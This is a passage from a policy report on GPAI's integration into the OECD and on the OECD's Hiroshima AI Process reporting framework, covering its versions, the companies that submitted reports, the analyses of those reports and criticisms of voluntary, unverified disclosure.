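The Plenary has met more regularly than the ministers. It first met in November 2024, and NICT counted the June 2026 meeting as the fifth. GPAI does most of its business in the Plenary, so it can keep working when a ministers' meeting is missed or delayed, but it then gets less political attention than its founders wanted.

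### Structure, budget and mission

Wyckoff's Brookings article attributes GPAI's earlier difficulties to three problems. The Montreal and Paris centres oversaw the working groups, so other members felt that Canada and France controlled the substance of the work. Funding was short and uncertain, because governments find it very hard to fund another government's institute and GPAI had attracted members by promising that it would cost them little. Staff turnover was high as a result.

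In Wyckoff's view, the most damaging problem was confusion about GPAI's mission. Experts thought they had joined to recommend policy, but the United States and some large European countries insisted that governments would make policy elsewhere and that GPAI should produce practical tools. The experts became frustrated, and GPAI produced few useful results, while the OECD went ahead with its definition of AI and its work on tracking AI incidents.

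Wyckoff was not a neutral observer. According to his Brookings biography, he ran the OECD's science and technology directorate for more than a decade and oversaw the creation of its AI working party. Someone from the Montreal or Paris centre might assign the blame differently. Still, the failed negotiations of 2023 and the members' complaint about overlapping secretariats support much of what he says about structure and money.

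The merger clearly helped with the budget, since OECD dues are steadier than voluntary contributions. It also gave all members a say in the work programme. The evidence on GPAI's mission is more mixed. GPAI has a clearer job than before, but much of that job is the OECD's existing work. Of the six projects that ministers highlighted in February 2026, four build on something the OECD already runs or publishes: its policy database, its catalogue of tools, the AI Policy Toolkit and the Reporting Framework. The other two concern new developments such as AI agents, and AI in agriculture and other sectors.

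### How equal is "equal footing"?

The concept note defines equal footing as "no distinctions or disparities between members in any aspect" of how the partnership works. GPAI has kept to this in some respects. Decisions require consensus, so Senegal can block a proposal as easily as Germany can. A country from outside the OECD has also shared the chair every year: India in 2024, Serbia in 2025 and Singapore in 2026.

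OECD members have a second chance to shape GPAI, through the OECD itself, that the partnership's other eight members do not have. GPAI's members approve their own budget, but it then becomes part of the overall OECD budget, which the OECD Council adopts. India and Brazil, which are not OECD members, have no vote on the Council. The partnership also follows the OECD's rules of procedure, and in June 2024 the OECD was still arranging for citizens of all GPAI members to be eligible for jobs in the Secretariat.

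The Secretariat also has an advantage because it prepares the outlines, writes the reports and calls the meetings. Members can reject a text, but a government with two or three officials working on AI will find it much easier to comment on a draft than to propose an alternative. Any capable secretariat would have this advantage, including a GPAI secretariat outside the OECD, but this one belongs to an organisation in which most GPAI members have a vote and eight do not.

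### The independence of the experts

The merger gave experts more access to governments but reduced their autonomy somewhat. The co-chairs of their working groups can now speak in the Plenary and sit on the Steering Group, where they may propose projects. This partly addresses the old complaint that governments ignored them. But governments nominate most of the experts, and the Plenary must approve anything published under the full GPAI name, so a report criticising one member's AI policy would need that member's consent.

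The associated brand is a partial remedy because it lets experts publish without unanimous approval, but they have to find funding elsewhere, often from the Canadian, French or Japanese government. Readers are also likely to give an associated paper less weight than one with both logos. The restrictions probably matter less for technical guidance, where governments have little reason to object, than for a panel meant to warn governments about risks they would prefer to play down. France and Canada's original idea was closer to such a panel.

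### Reach beyond richer countries

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* warned in 2020 that the OECD's AI observatory would need to represent the whole international community, not just OECD countries, to become the centre of global AI policy. India hoped the merger would help. Its government planned to expand the partnership to 65 members by the following February and reduce the dominance of EU countries, according to Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024). A year after that date, the partnership had 46 members. The two newcomers, Malta and Saudi Arabia, are high-income countries, although the New Delhi Declaration had promised a particular focus on low- and middle-income ones. Senegal is the only African member.

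Wyckoff considered the partnership diverse enough to avoid accusations of exclusion and small enough to act quickly. The first claim is doubtful for Africa. The fee is low, but an applicant also needs experts to nominate and a record of promoting responsible AI, and the countries that could gain most from GPAI's help may have neither.

GPAI's activities reach beyond its membership. Africans made up 12% of the participants at the Tokyo workshop. Officials from Southeast Asia discussed the AI Policy Toolkit in Bangkok in March 2026, with support from Japan and the United Kingdom, as NICT's *Report on Participation in the Second Co-creation Workshop* (2026) describes. In May the innovation workshops moved to Rio de Janeiro, their first location outside the centres' home cities, according to NICT's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026). Participants can influence the projects,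 but their governments have no part in approving the results.

Those governments have other choices. In July 2026 Oman became one of 29 founding members of a separate Global AI Cooperation Organisation, according to the Times of Oman's *Oman signs agreement to become founding member of Global AI Cooperation Organisation* (2026).

### Whether the United States will stay

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave 66 international organisations, including the IPCC, the model for Canada's original proposal. Neither the OECD nor GPAI appears in AP's *These are the 66 global organizations the Trump administration is leaving* (2026), and the OECD still lists the United States as a GPAI member. However, the administration was still reviewing other bodies at the time, according to the American Society of International Law. If the United States left only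 GPAI, the partnership would lose the home of several leading AI developers. If it also left the OECD, the remaining members would have to replace its share of the core budget or cut the work that the budget pays for.

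## What the OECD does for the Hiroshima Process

The OECD's first task for the Hiroshima Process was a report in the summer of 2023, a year before its AI work merged with GPAI's. Since 2024, the OECD has mainly built and run the Reporting Framework for the Code of Conduct.

### The 2023 report on generative AI

The G7 leaders wanted an early review of the opportunities and challenges of generative AI. The OECD Secretariat prepared a questionnaire for G7 members and drafted a report on the answers in July and August 2023, in time for the ministers' September meeting.

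The G7's statement after that meeting (G7, 2023) summarises the findings. Members were most concerned about transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, and security and safety. They saw opportunities in higher productivity, innovation and entrepreneurship, better healthcare and help with the climate crisis. The OECD's *G7 Hiroshima Process on Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes the results as a "snapshot in time" from the first half of 2023. They record what a small group of governments considered important and do not measure how likely or serious each risk is.

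The ministers based their common position on these priorities, and the ten candidate principles in the same statement cover many of the same topics. For example, the principle on watermarking corresponds to the concern about disinformation, and the principle on the world's greatest challenges corresponds to the hopes for healthcare and the climate. In October the G7 presented the finished Code as building on the September statement.

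It is hard to say how much the report changed the Code. The governments that answered the questionnaire also negotiated the text, so they would probably have raised the same subjects without it. But within about three months of the Hiroshima summit, the report had given them a shared list to work from.

### The request to monitor the Code

The G7's request to the OECD followed the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, in which ministers committed to monitoring how organisations apply the Code. G7 leaders reaffirmed the plan at their summit in Apulia. The OECD then drafted a questionnaire with experts from business, universities, research institutes and civil society.

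The OECD tested the draft between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the UK government. The organisations included global technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI systems. Five of the countries (Denmark, Israel, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland) were outside the G7. No organisations from France or Italy took part, even though Italy held the G7 presidency.

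The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September. By the digital ministers' meeting in October, the G7 had a work plan for the rest of the year. The OECD would compare the draft with existing reporting frameworks, cut duplication, build an online form and propose a brand for participating organisations. These tasks suggest that participants found the draft too long and too similar to existing frameworks.

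### How an organisation reports

The OECD launched the Reporting Framework on 7 February 2025. According to the OECD, thirteen companies had already pledged to use it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

An organisation can report if it is based in an OECD country, a GPAI country or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD Recommendation on AI. This rule excludes developers based in China and in some countries that support the G7's work through the Hiroshima Process Friends Group. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an assessment from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) counted 13 such Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 13, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, may qualify through the EU's adherence.

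The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* sets out the procedure:

1. The organisation answers every question and confirms that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge.
2. The OECD Secretariat checks that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. The OECD may also request supporting information that it does not publish.
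3. The OECD publishes the full report on its AI website and lists the organisation under the "HAIP Brand", a label for those that have committed to the Code and reported.
4. The organisation reports again within 12 months.

The Secretariat does not check whether the answers are true or the practices they describe are good. A listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the Code, as the law firm blog Inside Global Tech notes in *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025).

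The OECD can remove an organisation from the brand page for knowingly giving inaccurate information, acting inconsistently with its report or going more than a year without submitting a new one. Since the Secretariat doesn't check the substance of reports, it would usually depend on a journalist, researcher or employee to expose a false answer. The rule on annual reports is easier to apply. At the end of November 2026, the latest reports the OECD displayed from SoftBank and Preferred Networks were more than 19 months old. However, its list of reports is also an archive, so this doesn't prove that the two companies still have the brand.

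Version 1 had 39 questions under seven themes. The table is based on the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, which links each theme to actions in the Code.

| Theme | Actions covered | Questions | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | How the organisation classifies risks |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | How it limits access to model weights |
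| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | Whether it publishes its systems' capabilities and limits |
| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | Whether it trains staff in managing risk |
| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | How users can recognise AI-generated content |
| Research and investment | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | What safety research it supports |
| Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | Whether it supports digital education |

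### One answer, from question to publication

The first question in version 1 was how an organisation defines or classifies AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), Anthropic answers only by referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website.

Under its rules, the Secretariat only had to check that Anthropic had answered the question and that any links worked. The OECD published the answer as written, dated 15 April 2025, the deadline for the first round. To learn how Anthropic classifies risks, readers have to go to the company's website, which Anthropic can change without filing a new report.

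Most of Anthropic's other answers also point to the hub, but a few give information directly. For example, the company wrote that it teaches all new staff about its Responsible Scaling Policy and that it had signed an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

OpenAI gave a fuller answer to the first question. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI explained that it tracks several categories of risk and scores its models on each. A model with a "High" capability score needs additional safeguards. The answer summarizes a policy that OpenAI wrote and publishes elsewhere, but readers can compare it directly with another company's answer.

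### The first round of reports

The OECD published 19 reports in April 2025, listed in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and published another six by the end of December. All 13 companies that had pledged in February to report did so during the year, although Amazon reported only on 31 October.

Nine of the 25 reports came from Japan and seven from the United States. None came from France, Italy or the United Kingdom. The participants ranged from Microsoft to a private school in South Korea, and their reports varied widely in length. Bogen and colleagues list Anthropic's at 10 pages, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60.

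In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of 20 of the reports, the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* gives its main findings:

- Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms paid more attention to risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of testing for them.
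- Companies that sell to consumers tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts.
- Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few used watermarks or similar technical markers. Larger firms were still piloting them.
- Organisations often worked with universities and governments, and less often with civil society.

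The finding on watermarks is useful because it shows a gap between what companies were doing and Action 7 of the Code, which calls for such tools. However, the OECD (2025) led its press release with the message that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The reports alone cannot support this message, because the developers wrote them and the OECD did not check their contents.

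Hersey (2025) was more critical of the format in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a commentary for the news service MLex. Hersey noted that the reports varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured questionnaire. Hersey also noted how often organisations cited EU law as an influence on their AI governance.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 of the reports, interviewed people who had designed or used the framework, and surveyed the wider AI community. They recruited the 110 survey respondents through professional networks and mailing lists, so the sample is not representative. Thirteen of the 24 organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with information on particular models, and one focused on models. A reader comparing two reports might therefore be comparing one organisation's general practices with another's information on a particular model.

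Few organisations gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. About a third relied heavily on links. Bogen and colleagues suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail in their reports, despite having the staff to give more, because they prefer to direct readers to documents they control. Anthropic's report fits that description, though the company's reasons may be different.

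### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the reporting framework on 28 May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 digital ministers in Paris, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries (OECD, 2026). It wanted a simpler form that would attract both smaller firms and companies that use AI without developing models.

Organisations now begin by identifying themselves as model developers, application developers or deployers, and they can choose more than one role. A company that builds a customer service product on someone else's model, for example, is an application developer. In the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, each question is labelled with the roles it is meant for. The question about sources of training data is mainly for model developers, while the one about protecting privacy is for all roles.

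Many questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. For the question on finding risks, an organisation can tick internal red-teaming, independent red-teaming, public benchmarks and more than a dozen other practices. If it uses independent red-teamers, it can also state whether a national AI safety or security institute takes part. A separate question covers how it decides that a severe risk has become "unreasonable".

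The questions on AI agents are new. Question 14 is whether the organisation develops or deploys AI agents. If so, it ticks the controls it uses, such as limits on which tools an agent can use, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, and logs of what the agent did, or "Not currently implemented" if it has none. Elsewhere in the form, organisations can describe how they assess the risks of several agents interacting.

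### The 2026 reports

More than 50 organisations pledged to use version 2.0, but fewer than half of those on the OECD's list had published a report by the end of November. On 2 October, the OECD published 31 reports submitted between June and September, and it published four more in November. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* invites further reports for its next full analysis by 15 January 2027, a cut-off the OECD had originally set at 1 September 2026.

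About half of the 31 organisations were new. The biggest change was in France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. It went from no reports in 2025 to nine, the most of any country. The United Kingdom and Italy still had none.

The table shows whether leading AI developers appear in the OECD list of submissions.

| Developer | 2025 | 2026, to the end of November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
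| OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Probably |
| Amazon | Yes | No, despite a pledge |
| Cohere | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta | No | No |
| xAI | No | No |

The first detailed results concern agents and come from the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a December 2026 post by two of its staff. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those reported specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, meaning the model together with the tools, data and other systems it can reach.

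That last figure is probably the most informative. How much harm an agent can do depends heavily on what it can access. The same model is more dangerous with access to a company's payment system than without it. The number might be low partly because some answers were brief, since a company could assess the whole system and not mention it. But a figure like this would have been harder to get from version 1, which had no separate question on agents.

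### The dispute over voluntary reporting

The OECD's main argument for the framework has always been that it makes companies' reports comparable. At the launch in 2025, its Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, promoted "comparable reporting" as a way to build trust in AI. Business at OECD (2025), which represents companies at the organisation, welcomed a common format but stressed that companies would report at their own discretion.

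Reports made under version 1 were not very comparable. Version 2.0 is better, because anyone can now count how many organisations claim to use a particular safeguard. Readers still need the written explanations to judge the safeguard itself. Two companies could both tick the box for independent red-teaming even if one gave outside testers two days with a finished product and the other gave them two months with an unreleased model.

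Supporters also argue that companies can reuse work they have already done. In June 2026, CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared version 2.0 with the EU AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, by two CeSIA researchers, reports that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules also cover. Of those, 58% align strongly or partly with the EU requirements, which is about 46% of all the questions. A company that has prepared evidence for EU regulators therefore has a head start on roughly half the form, though the partly aligned questions may still require a fair amount of extra work.

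The overlap with EU law can also be a weakness of the framework, because a company's report may describe only work that the law already required. The report still makes information about that work public, and it may add more for companies or subjects that EU law does not cover.

Some of the praise comes from participants. Paula Goldman of Salesforce, writing in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, argued that differing national rules are a major obstacle to responsible AI and that companies need a common framework. Salesforce has reported in both rounds and contributed to version 2.0, and it would benefit from fewer sets of rules. Several participants in the first round also told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified responsibilities and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This benefit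 is plausible and doesn't depend on outsiders believing the report.

The main criticisms concern the OECD's lack of power to compel companies. Meta and xAI have not reported, Amazon and Mistral AI have not fulfilled their 2026 pledges, and none of the four faces a penalty. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework had submitted reports by late 2025. They also judged most answers "high-level and difficult to verify", and recommended that organisations disclose which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked.

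Bogen and colleagues support the framework overall. They disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and that one of the team, Joshua Meltzer, had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time of publication. Their criticisms are largely about how little companies such as these reveal, so the ties don't explain the criticisms.

The OECD's reply, in its post on the first round, is that the reports are good-faith contributions that complement regulation. Participants had objected strongly to any ranking, and the OECD warns that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage organisations from taking part. This concern has some merit, since few companies would tick "Not currently implemented" if doing so led to a low score.

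But the OECD could verify some answers without ranking anyone. Its rules already allow it to request unpublished evidence, so it could pick a few factual claims each year, such as whether outside experts tested a particular model, and ask for proof. This would need more staff, and some companies might stop reporting, but the "HAIP Brand" would be worth more to those that stayed.

Checks of this kind would matter more if reports started to carry financial rewards. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers take good reports into account when choosing suppliers, which would give companies a stronger incentive both to report and to exaggerate.
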